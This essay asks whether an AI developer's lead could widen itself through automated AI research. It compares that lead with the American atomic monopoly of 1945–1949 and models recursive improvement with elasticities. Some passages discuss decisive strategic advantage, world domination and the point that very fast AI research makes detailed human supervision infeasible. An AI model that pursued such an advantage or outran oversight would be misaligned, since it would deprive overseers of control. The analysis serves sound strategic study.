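# Can an AI lead widen itself? Automated research compared with the atomic monopoly

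## The argument that an AI lead could widen itself

Building AI consists largely of writing code, running experiments and judging the results, and AI systems can do some of that work. The developer with the best AI may therefore also have the best help in making the next one, which could widen its lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but people still had to design each new bomb.

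A compounding lead grows because being ahead speeds the leader's further progress. A static lead does not speed its owner's progress, though it may last for years. Several writers have suggested that a lead in AI would compound, and some also hope that the leader, or the world as a whole, could use the time to put defences in place before dangerous capabilities spread.

### Lead in time and lead in capability

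A lead in time is the number of months the follower (a developer or country that is behind) takes to match what the leader can do today. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's technology is on the same date, measured as a ratio or a difference in score. People often treat the two as interchangeable, which is harmless while the pace of progress is steady but very misleading when it changes.

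Suppose capability doubles every twelve months and the follower travels the same path six months behind. The leader's systems are then 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower's. Now suppose progress becomes ten times faster, with a doubling every 1.2 months, and the follower speeds up in the same way six months after the leader. The lead in time is still six months, but once both are moving at the new pace, the leader's systems are 2^(6/1.2), or 32, times as capable as the follower's.

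Suppose instead that both speed up on the same day, perhaps because the leader sells access to its systems. The ratio then stays at 1.4, but the same acceleration cuts the leader's margin from half a year to 0.6 months, or about eighteen days, because the follower covers the distance faster.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) based their account of an AI arms race on the case where the follower speeds up late. They argued that rivals only a few months behind might be many technological generations behind in capability. They thought a gap of that size was much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let a leading power safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Defences, however, take time to install, so a 32-fold advantage held for six months protects a power grid only if someone can install the protection within those six months.

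### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that AI could improve AI dates back at least to the mid-1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good (1966) reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* reprints a passage in which Good also says it is more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

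Good's passage leaves out the rate of improvement, which matters for a lead. If each machine is better than the last by a smaller and smaller margin, the sequence can go on forever without an intelligence explosion. The passage also leaves out rivals, which matter for a lead too, and mentions only "man" and the machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". A participant in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the relevant chapter, defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This requires far more than being ahead of a rival. Bostrom also wrote of "superpowers" in fields such as hacking or technology development. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in that field substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation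 combined.

In the same discussion, the researcher Paul Christiano doubted that ordinary growth could take anyone past that threshold. A team with a billion-dollar budget could raise its productivity 10,000-fold and still account for a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change might be enough, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. KatjaGrace added that until AI systems produce most of the improvement in AI, most of it comes from the rest of the world, which must then be improving at a similar speed.

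Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader need not out-innovate everyone else combined to pull further ahead. In a toy model, each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world publishes 90 innovations a year, while the leader hoards 12 a year and the runner-up 10. After one year the leader can draw on 102 innovations and the runner-up on 100. After five years the totals are 510 and 500. The leader's margin has grown from 2 to 10, although it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

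Strictly, that lead does not compound. The leader's rate never rises, the ratio stays at 1.02, and after five years the runner-up is still only about five weeks behind. The lead would compound if a project's rate of innovation rose with the number of innovations it can use. Kokotajlo left this effect out of the simple version, but then argued that it should occur and would make the gap grow much faster.

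He combined this with the point about time. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be like a lead of 30 to 300 years in that era, and he judged that 30 years would have been enough for one power to beat the rest of the world. His argument also requires the leader to keep its technology secret. As he recalled, England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought an AI project would be much easier to seal than an economy. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, since people and their institutions would stay much as they are. He called his case an argument by analogy, and put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more, even with gradual progress.

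### Who draws the atomic contrast

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare advanced AI with the atomic bomb, including the brief American monopoly. Most of these comparisons stress similarities. For example, *The Free World Must Prevail*, a Situational Awareness essay on competition with China, predicts a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. According to Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom also treats the bomb as a parallel, saying that the United States could have tried to use its head start to become an unchallengeable world power but was held back by human considerations.

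The argument depends on a difference between AI and nuclear weapons, which Shulman and Armstrong came close to stating in 2011. They compared the possible gap between AI powers with the intervals between the first nuclear tests, and argued that a large AI speed-up would let the leader make its monopoly permanent at much lower cost than the United States could have kept its own. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 essay in Time, compares the roughly four-year atomic monopoly with the possibility that AI might automate AI research and give the first nation to have it an "expanding lead" in both defensive and offensive power.

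Most of the defensive half of the argument comes from Drexler, but he does not compare an AI lead with the atomic monopoly in his chapters on strategic advantage, defence and centralisation. Linking that comparison to his case for preparation is a reconstruction.

### Drexler's services and the case for preparation

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed starting from how people already build and use AI. Earlier discussions of advanced AI had usually assumed a single machine with its own goals that rewrites itself to become cleverer. In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, AI consists of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. His favourite example is translation. A better translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry and history, but it would use that knowledge only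 to translate.

Research and development is also a collection of tasks, and developers can automate them one at a time. Drexler argued that AI can come to automate and speed up any human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. He noted that in 2017 researchers were already using software to search for better network designs and training methods, though people still had to define what the software searched through.

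One of the services develops new services. When someone asks for a capability that does not exist yet, a set of systems interprets the request, suggests designs, builds and tests one, and monitors it in use. The collection can therefore expand to almost any task without needing any single system that can do everything. Improvement is recursive because each generation of tools helps build the next, but no system modifies itself. Drexler concluded that Good's intelligence explosion, if it came, would happen this way.

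The deduction is sound, but it shows only the direction of the effect. Knowing that AI can speed up every research task is not enough to determine by how much or how soon, or what happens when a few slow tasks hold up the rest.

Drexler then made a claim about order. Technology good enough to build a powerful autonomous agent could more easily provide services, so highly capable services will, or readily could, come first. During that interval people would have very strong tools and no hostile agent of similar strength would yet exist to resist their use. This is what he meant by unopposed preparation. He sketched the work in four parts:

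- design contests in which "red teams" invent attacks and "blue teams" invent defences, in simulations tilted towards the attackers;
- deployment of the resulting security systems ahead of need, with more resources than they should require;
- surveillance good enough to set a reliable upper limit on what untrusted actors could physically do;
- physical measures to forestall whatever threats remain.

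He argued that in a world prepared like this, superintelligence alone would not give anyone a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because a superpower depends on everyone else being weak.

In Drexler's account, civilisation as a whole holds the lead over dangerous agents that nobody has built yet, whereas in the argument about an AI race, one company or country holds it over rivals that already exist and can object. Surveillance of everyone's physical capabilities would amount to a treaty if the major powers agreed to it, but would be close to conquest if one of them imposed it on the others. Drexler explicitly set these political questions aside, though he warned that an attempt to take control of the world could provoke pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors. In the 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he made stability depend on preparing beforehand and on "aligned goals among many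 actors".

He was agnostic about whether a leader would pull away. He wrote that automated research is compatible with many competing groups, but that steeply accelerating progress driven by proprietary tools could open wide gaps between them.

Drexler revised part of this picture after the release of the language model GPT-4 in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, showed that one general technology could translate, summarise and write code, with some adaptation for each job. He also conceded that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them even though services had reduced the need for them. This makes the gap between capable services and powerful agents look shorter, and unopposed preparation for defence depends on that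 gap. He still thought the services model fitted what had happened, and observed that strongly recursive improvement in basic research had not yet occurred. His reassessment did not cover the chapters on defence and centralisation.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the claim that a lead in AI could widen itself and buy time for defence runs as follows:

1. AI systems speed up AI research.
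2. The effect is strong enough to feed itself: faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.
3. The gain stays with the leader.
4. The lead that results gives its holder usable time.
5. In that time the leader can entrench defences, meaning that it deploys them so widely that they still protect after followers have caught up.

The argument draws on Good for the idea of feedback, on Shulman, Armstrong and Kokotajlo for rivalry, and on Drexler for defences. Any one step could be false even if the others are true. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance of being true.

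If AI does not speed up AI research, an AI lead is static, like the atomic one. There would be no reason to expect the lead to grow by itself, or to treat a small head start as a large one. The lead could still be long and useful, because a leader that has scarce chips and keeps its secrets well might stay ahead for years and have all the time it needed for defence.

If AI speeds up research but the speedup does not compound, the pace of progress rises and then levels off, or keeps rising only as fast as the supply of researchers and computing allows. The leader may still gain ground for a while because it gets the speedup first, but that does not imply the runaway gap of many generations that Shulman and Armstrong had in mind.

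Even if AI does accelerate research, the argument could fail through diffusion, in which followers gain the leader's advances through publication, imitation, hiring, theft or access to products. This is the worst failure for anyone counting on a period of safety. Everyone would speed up together, as in the case where a six-month margin shrank to eighteen days, and dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, with less time to prepare. Kokotajlo replied that leaks will not speed up as much as research, but he did not claim much confidence in this and allowed that new AI tools might make spying easier.

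A leader might also be far ahead in capability but have no usable lead time. In the essay in Time, rivals who see a nation on the verge of runaway AI progress threaten to sabotage its data centres, and the writers expect this to become normal. The leader may use up its margin staying in front. It may also have trouble with its own systems, since Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that running AI very fast, or in very many copies, speeds up research but makes detailed human supervision infeasible. A leader that slows down to check its work uses up some of its lead time and has less left for defences.

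Finally, the defences may not last. To entrench them, the leader has to build defences that still work once followers have the capability it has today, and install them in places it may not control, such as hospitals, utilities and other countries. If attackers can eventually get round them, the lead has only postponed the danger. This last step also depends least on the rest of the chain, because a static lead that lasted long enough would allow the same work. So would an agreement among several powers to prepare together, which is nearer to what Drexler described.

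## What the atomic lead of 1945–1949 did for its owner

The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years and six weeks, from the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The lead was mostly static, but American weapons did improve a great deal in those years and shortly afterwards, and some of that improvement depended on the earlier bombs.

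### A very small arsenal

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | Weapons in stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
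| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 35.25 |

One megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. The average weapon of 1945 had a yield of 0.02 megatons, or 20 kilotons. From 1948 the United States retired older weapons, so the stockpile grew by less than the number built.

Germain (1991), who spent three decades in the American weapons laboratories, points out in *The Evolution of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Design* that counts like these usually refer to 30 June. The 1945 figure must be for a later date, since the Trinity test was not until July. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 weapons for the ends of 1945 to 1949. Each of these numbers is, to the nearest weapon, halfway between the official count for that year and the count for the next. The group probably estimated its year-end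 figures from the official mid-year ones, which would explain why the two series differ and mean that the table is not an independent count.

In 1947 the United States was the only nuclear power, with no rival in sight, yet it built four bombs, down from seven the year before. Its stockpile then roughly quadrupled in 1948 and more than tripled in 1949, and that growth on its own could be mistaken for a lead widening itself.

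On 3 April 1947, about two-fifths of the way through the monopoly, President Truman learned how small the arsenal was. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes the meeting. The commission, a civilian agency, had taken over from the Army that January. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, gave Truman a short report with a blank where the number of bombs should have been, and said the number aloud. Truman then read that none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and that the military crews who would replace them were still in training.

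### What held production back

Every atomic bomb starts from uranium ore. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Engineers can separate out the uranium-235 in an enrichment plant, or put the uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Either way they need a very large plant. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that separation alone took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme.

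The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran very well after the war, but the only bomb design that used uranium-235, the type dropped on Hiroshima, wasted most of the uranium. Half of the production system therefore could not be put to good use until there was a better design.

The three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium were wearing out. Running them through 1945 had made the graphite blocks at their centres swell, which distorted the tubes that held the uranium and carried the cooling water. The Army shut down the oldest reactor early in 1946 to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power. By 1947, Hewlett and Duncan report, plutonium output was a fraction of its wartime rate. Making plutonium for the first bombs had damaged the reactors needed to make more, which is close to the opposite of a lead that compounds.

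Hanford also supplied the polonium for initiators, the small components that release neutrons to start the explosion. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), technical trouble seemed likely for a time to force Hanford to close at least partially. Polonium loses half its strength in under five months, so the Army could not have relied on a large stockpile of initiators.

Uranium ore was short as well. The commission expected 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year to April 1948, most of it from one mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, and nearly all of that would go straight into production. The chemical plants at Hanford made the shortage worse because they recovered only the plutonium from the reactor fuel and sent the remaining uranium, which was most of it, into underground waste tanks.

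The programme had also lost many of its people. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was by then "but a shell of the wartime organization", in Hewlett and Duncan's words. Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945, and those who stayed lived in housing that was poor even by wartime standards. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory during the war, now chaired the commission's scientific advisers. In February 1947 he concluded from the reports they had received that nobody had seriously explored new weapons for seventeen months.

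Finally, the United States ran very few tests. It set off eight nuclear explosions during the monopoly. Two destroyed Japanese cities, and two more, at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, measured the effects of the Nagasaki type of bomb on warships. Only Trinity and three shots in 1948 were trials of new designs. The 1948 shots took place on a remote Pacific atoll and required nearly 10,000 servicemen.

### What a finished bomb could contribute

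If the plants deliver a mass *M* of plutonium or enriched uranium in a year and each bomb needs a mass *m*, the number of bombs built that year is about *M*/*m*. For example, if the plants deliver 60 kilograms and each bomb needs 6, that makes ten bombs.

More ore and sounder reactors raise *M*. Better designs, which come from physicists, calculations and tests, lower *m*. The formula does not include the existing stockpile, so a country with 13 bombs and a country with 1,300 would build the same number next year if they had the same plants, staff and designs. For a lead to compound, the stockpile would have to raise *M* or lower *m*, but stored bombs do not help a country mine ore, repair reactors or design bombs that use less plutonium.

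A bomb can produce knowledge only if someone explodes it. Each test gave physicists measurements that they could use to improve the next design, though people still did the rest of the research. Each test also consumed the device, and the three shots of 1948 came out of a programme with only about fifty weapons.

The closest thing to compounding in the atomic programme was the idea of a breeder, a reactor that would end up with more fuel than it started with. Each nucleus that splits releases, on average, slightly more than two neutrons. One of them has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. If the second turns an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium, the reactor has replaced the atom it used up, and an occasional third neutron can add to the stock.

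In 1947 the breeder reactor was still far from working. The physicist Walter Zinn told the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers that the six reactors then under development would use up about 34 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and might make as much as 14 kilograms of new fissile material. They would also tie up 280 kilograms as fuel, competing with the weapons programme for it. The chemist Glenn Seaborg advised that any large increase in plutonium would depend more on building additional ordinary reactors than on breeding. Even a successful breeder would have increased the supply of material without speeding up weapon design.

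### What did accumulate

According to *Operation SANDSTONE*, a Los Alamos account of the 1948 tests, the laboratory set aside more efficient bomb designs during the war so that it could finish simpler ones. Sandstone was the first chance to try some of the more efficient designs. All three shots, in April and May 1948, succeeded, with yields of 37, 49 and 18 kilotons.

Better design could stand in for material because of compression. A bomb of the Nagasaki type uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Squeezing packs the atoms closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one before it escapes. According to Germain, if the whole system is compressed, the critical mass (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction) falls with the square of the compression. Doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, and a ten per cent increase cuts it by about 17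 per cent. The new designs also used uranium-235 in bombs of this type, which finally made efficient use of the Oak Ridge plants' output.

The Sandstone tests can explain little of the jump from 13 weapons to 50, because the last test was in mid-May 1948 and the count of 50 dates from the end of June. Most of that increase must have come from fixing production problems. The tests contributed more to the rise to 170 and then 299. The United States retired 135 weapons in 1950, equal to about four-fifths of the summer 1949 stockpile, which is a further sign of the tests' effect. Much of the arsenal built during the monopoly was out of date within a year of its end, though many of the retired weapons probably returned to the stockpile with improved components, because the Department of Energy counts conversions and modifications as retirements.

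In 1947 technicians were still making bombs by hand in laboratories, and each major component had a single source. Over the next few years the commission moved this work to something like an assembly line, at Sandia in Albuquerque and in new plants elsewhere. It also worked on a chemical process, Redox, that would recover the uranium as well as the plutonium, and it brought new reactors into operation at Hanford in 1949 and 1950.

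Economists call this kind of improvement learning by doing. People who have made something many times make it faster and with less waste. This is a mild form of feedback, since each bomb makes the next one a little easier to build. Suppose that every doubling of total output cuts the effort per bomb by a fifth, an invented but ordinary figure. The United States had built 13 bombs by 1947 and 179 by 1949, so on this assumption the effort per bomb fell by more than half. Building another 166 would cut it by slightly less than a fifth. The gains shrink unless output keeps doubling, and the follower gets the same gains when it starts producing.

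The skill gained through learning by doing was in the workers, tools and procedures, not in the bombs. If someone had locked all 13 bombs in a vault in the summer of 1947, the people at Los Alamos and Hanford would have kept learning at the same rate. But locking away an AI system that does research would slow its makers down.

The strongest case against the word "static" is the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. It uses a fission bomb as its trigger, because nothing else available could make the fuel hot and dense enough. The country with good fission bombs therefore had something that it needed for the next weapon. But needing the earlier invention is one thing, and getting help from it in finding the later one is another. The physicist Enrico Fermi urged work on a hydrogen bomb in February 1947, when the United States had owned possible triggers for a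 year and a half. Los Alamos did not find a design that worked until early 1951, and its prospects had seemed to be getting worse in the months before. What was missing was an idea, which came from Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller. (Hewlett and Duncan add that secrecy rules kept them from giving either man proper credit.)

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet programme began with a good deal of shared knowledge. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and he published the finding soon after. Ord describes how Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie then each realised, within about a week, that a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard, who had kept quiet about chain reactions since thinking of them in 1933, tried to persuade the others to keep quiet too. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, and by April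 1939 any physicist who read *Nature* could see that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

The American government itself then released more information. Shortly after Hiroshima it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. Lilienthal later complained to the Senate of serious authorised breaches of security, referring to this report. Hewlett and Duncan thought the criticism unfair, because Smyth had included only what the government could not reasonably have kept secret and had left out many important details of the bomb's design. Still, the Americans had pursued several methods of separating uranium at once because they did not know which would succeed, and a follower who knows which methods worked can spend less on the others.

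The explosions showed the most important fact, that a bomb could be built. Early in the war many scientists had doubted that it was worth trying, because the industrial effort looked impossibly large. The American programme spent little money in its first three years, under a badly run committee, and over a hundred times as much in the next three. The Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. After Hiroshima, Soviet leaders no longer had to wonder whether the investment could produce a working weapon, and Stalin made the bomb a top priority.

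The first Soviet bomb closely followed the Nagasaki design, which the Soviet Union had obtained through espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at the laboratory, passed on information too. The theft was valuable because, as Ord explains, the hardest part of a plutonium bomb was working out how to compress the metal, while producing the plutonium was comparatively simple and cheap.

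Soviet scientists had the essentials of the design in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. They needed uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union, and a reactor to put it in. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of his first plutonium reactor by about a year. The time saved by spying and by the German uranium cannot simply be added together, because design and plutonium production ran in parallel and the slower one set the date of the test. Most of the four years seems to have gone on construction. Secrecy about the design failed almost at once, and the lead lasted as long as it did because plants and ore are much harder to acquire than ideas and code.

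American secrecy also caused problems at home. The laboratories could not freely exchange results, and members of Oppenheimer's committee had to close their notebooks while a commissioner recited the size of the stockpile. The government had a poor idea of how long its lead would last. The historian Houghton writes that the Soviet test shocked the American intelligence establishment. Weather aircraft had picked up the radioactive debris on paper filters, but according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials would not accept that the monopoly was over until they saw corroborating intelligence.

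### The hydrogen-bomb interval

If the American lead had compounded, the next major weapon should have opened a wider gap than the atomic bomb did. The United States tested Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb containing fusion fuel in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The gap was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test is counted.

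The nine months between Mike and the Soviet test of 1953 are a poor comparison because the devices were so different. The Soviet device had a yield of about 0.4 megatons, most of it from fission, while Mike reached about 10 megatons. Mike used a separate fission bomb to set off a second stage of fusion fuel, which the Soviet device lacked. But Mike was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. The table compares similar devices as far as possible.

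| Achievement | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission explosion | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| First successful use of fusion fuel in a fission bomb | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |
| First two-stage design that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 | November 1955 | 21 months |

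By every measure the gap was shorter than the first one. Fuchs's spying cannot explain this, because Britain arrested him in February 1950, a year before Los Alamos found the design that worked. The Soviet programme seems to have become much stronger in its own right.

Two weapons are a very small sample, and the two races were different. In 1945 the Soviet Union was recovering from an invasion and had barely started, while by 1950 it had working reactors, trained staff and a tested bomb. The Americans had also not been trying very hard to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it to continue in January 1950, after the Soviet test had alarmed Washington, so American effort partly depended on Soviet progress. Changes this large could hide a weak feedback from one American weapon to the next, but a feedback strong enough to let a leader pull away whatever its rival did is hard to reconcile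 with a gap that shrank.

### Why there was no lasting control

A common view is that the monopoly gave little power because the early bombs were too few, too weak and too hard to deliver. This is clearly right for the first half of the period. The United States had no assembled bombs in April 1947, and its stockpile in mid-1949 had less than half the explosive force of the Mike test. American Diplomacy mentions an estimate that the armed forces needed about 400 bombs. The United States had 170 when the monopoly ended and passed 400 only in 1951.

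The view is less convincing for the last year or so. By mid-1949 the United States could have destroyed many cities if its bombers had got through, and by about 1950 it had around 225 aircraft able to carry atomic weapons. Soviet leaders did not know exactly how many bombs the United States had, so the arsenal might have frightened them more than its real size justified. Scarcity therefore cannot be the whole reason that Washington did not use its position more aggressively. Walker reports Bostrom's suggestion that human considerations held the Americans back, which may be part of the explanation. But scarcity did shorten the period in which Washington had a real choice, because the United States had a substantial arsenal and no nuclear rival for closer to fourteen months of its four-year lead.

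Much of the delay came from manufacturing the invention in large numbers. Software faces less of this delay because copying a finished program takes almost no time, though running many copies of an AI system requires many chips.

The main attempt to turn the monopoly into a permanent settlement was the Baruch Plan of 1946. It grew out of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a State Department study that proposed an international authority to run the world's uranium mines and fuel plants, spread among countries so that none could gain supremacy by seizing those on its territory. The version Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations included penalties that no veto could block. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

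A national defence was no easier to establish. Having atomic bombs does not stop another country's from exploding. Hewlett and Duncan list better weapons, more plutonium and new reactors as the priorities that the commission's advisers set in the spring of 1947, and mention no defensive system among them. The United States was spending its time on repairing and enlarging its lead, and had already lost a year and a half to drift before the commission took over.

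Control of uranium ore was the nearest thing to a defence that might have outlasted the monopoly. By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, and the shortage slowed the Soviet programme. But low-grade ore is common in many countries, and the Soviet Union was willing to pay to extract it, so the shortage was not a lasting barrier.

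## Theory: when AI research speeds itself up

Unlike a stored bomb, an AI system can help design its successor. This feedback might keep accelerating progress for years or only a few months, or it might leave progress only a little faster than before. The outcome depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The simplest case is a single developer with no rivals, a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips.

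### The acceleration condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level. If a developer needed 1,000 units of computing last year and needs 500 now, its efficiency has doubled. They estimate that the efficiency of training a system to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

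The first version of the model, taken from the economist Charles Jones, has only human researchers. The number of improvements depends on how many researchers there are and how efficient the algorithms already are. Existing efficiency could make further improvements easier, because past discoveries lead to new ones, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

Economists measure such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If a farmer spreads 1 per cent more fertiliser and harvests 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

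Let *A* be efficiency and *N* the amount that research adds to it in a month, so that the monthly growth rate is *N*/*A*. Suppose *A* rises by 1 per cent and *N* rises by *e* per cent as a result. The growth rate then changes by about *e* − 1 per cent. If *e* is 0.4, the researchers add slightly more each month than before, but the growth rate falls by about 0.6 per cent because *A* has risen faster than *N*. The growth rate rises only if *e* is greater than 1.

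The condition does not seem to hold with human researchers alone. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the elasticity well below 1, so those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the condition does not hold without further feedback.

The next stage adds AI. Efficiency and training compute (the computing that goes into training a system) together determine how capable the AI is, and capable AI helps the staff find improvements. Efficiency now affects new improvements in two ways, directly and through the AI. The strength of the effect through the AI is the product of two elasticities. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises new improvements by 1.6 per cent, the effect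 is 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. Adding the direct effect gives the total elasticity, *E*:

*E* = (direct effect of efficiency on new improvements) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements)

Acceleration is self-sustaining if *E* is greater than 1. In the atomic programme the part in the second bracket was close to zero.

The table uses invented figures to show what different values of *E* imply. The first doubling of efficiency always takes twelve months, and each later doubling takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before. The direct effect is 0.2 in every row, so the top row represents a developer whose AI gives no help.

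| Total elasticity | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 20.9 | 36.4 | 63.3 | 110.3 | 243 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.3 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 41 |

If *E* is below 1, growth gradually dies out. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and any small change in *E* would make it either die out or accelerate. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if *E* stayed at 1.3, there would be infinitely many doublings within 64 months. That is physically impossible, so *E* would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish self-sustaining acceleration, which may last only for a while, from an intelligence explosion, in which capability would go to infinity in finite time.

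Feedback below the threshold is too weak to sustain itself, but it can still speed up progress a great deal. A developer at 0.7 completes five doublings in about eight years, while the developer without AI help needs twenty. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's feedback below the threshold but strengthening.

### Why full automation is not enough

An intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the developer run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it will take longer, even with twice as many researchers.

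Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The paper compares two scenarios, both with no people involved and with each doubling needing more papers than the last. In the first, progress fizzles because the next doublings need 6 papers and then 18. Two researchers take three months to write the 6, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the 18. In the second, progress explodes because the second doubling needs only 3 papers, and each later one needs half as many again as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and by this arithmetic efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

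They summarise the balance in a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of copies keeps pace with efficiency, *r* is above 1 exactly when *E* is. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1, with a range of about 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

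These estimates are less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledge that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates. The underlying data also cover years when computing was growing very fast. If some of the progress came from extra chips for experiments, crediting all of it to researchers overstates *r*.

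Early gains could be large even if progress later fizzles out. Eth and Davidson suppose that efficiency is doubling every month when full automation arrives. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they think is roughly the current pace of improvement in the most advanced systems when hardware is included. Progress would then slow sharply in the following years. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

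### What can break the loop

The elasticities can change as AI improves. If two inputs are strong complements, a shortage of one makes extra amounts of the other nearly useless. Better AI then has less effect on research, and *E* can fall below 1 after being above it.

AI might learn to write code and run experiments well before it has the judgement to choose which questions are worth asking. Suppose research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over half of them, the staff can concentrate on the other half and go at most twice as fast. Automating 90 per cent allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and 99 per cent a hundredfold one. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that do not improve come to make up most of the total cost.

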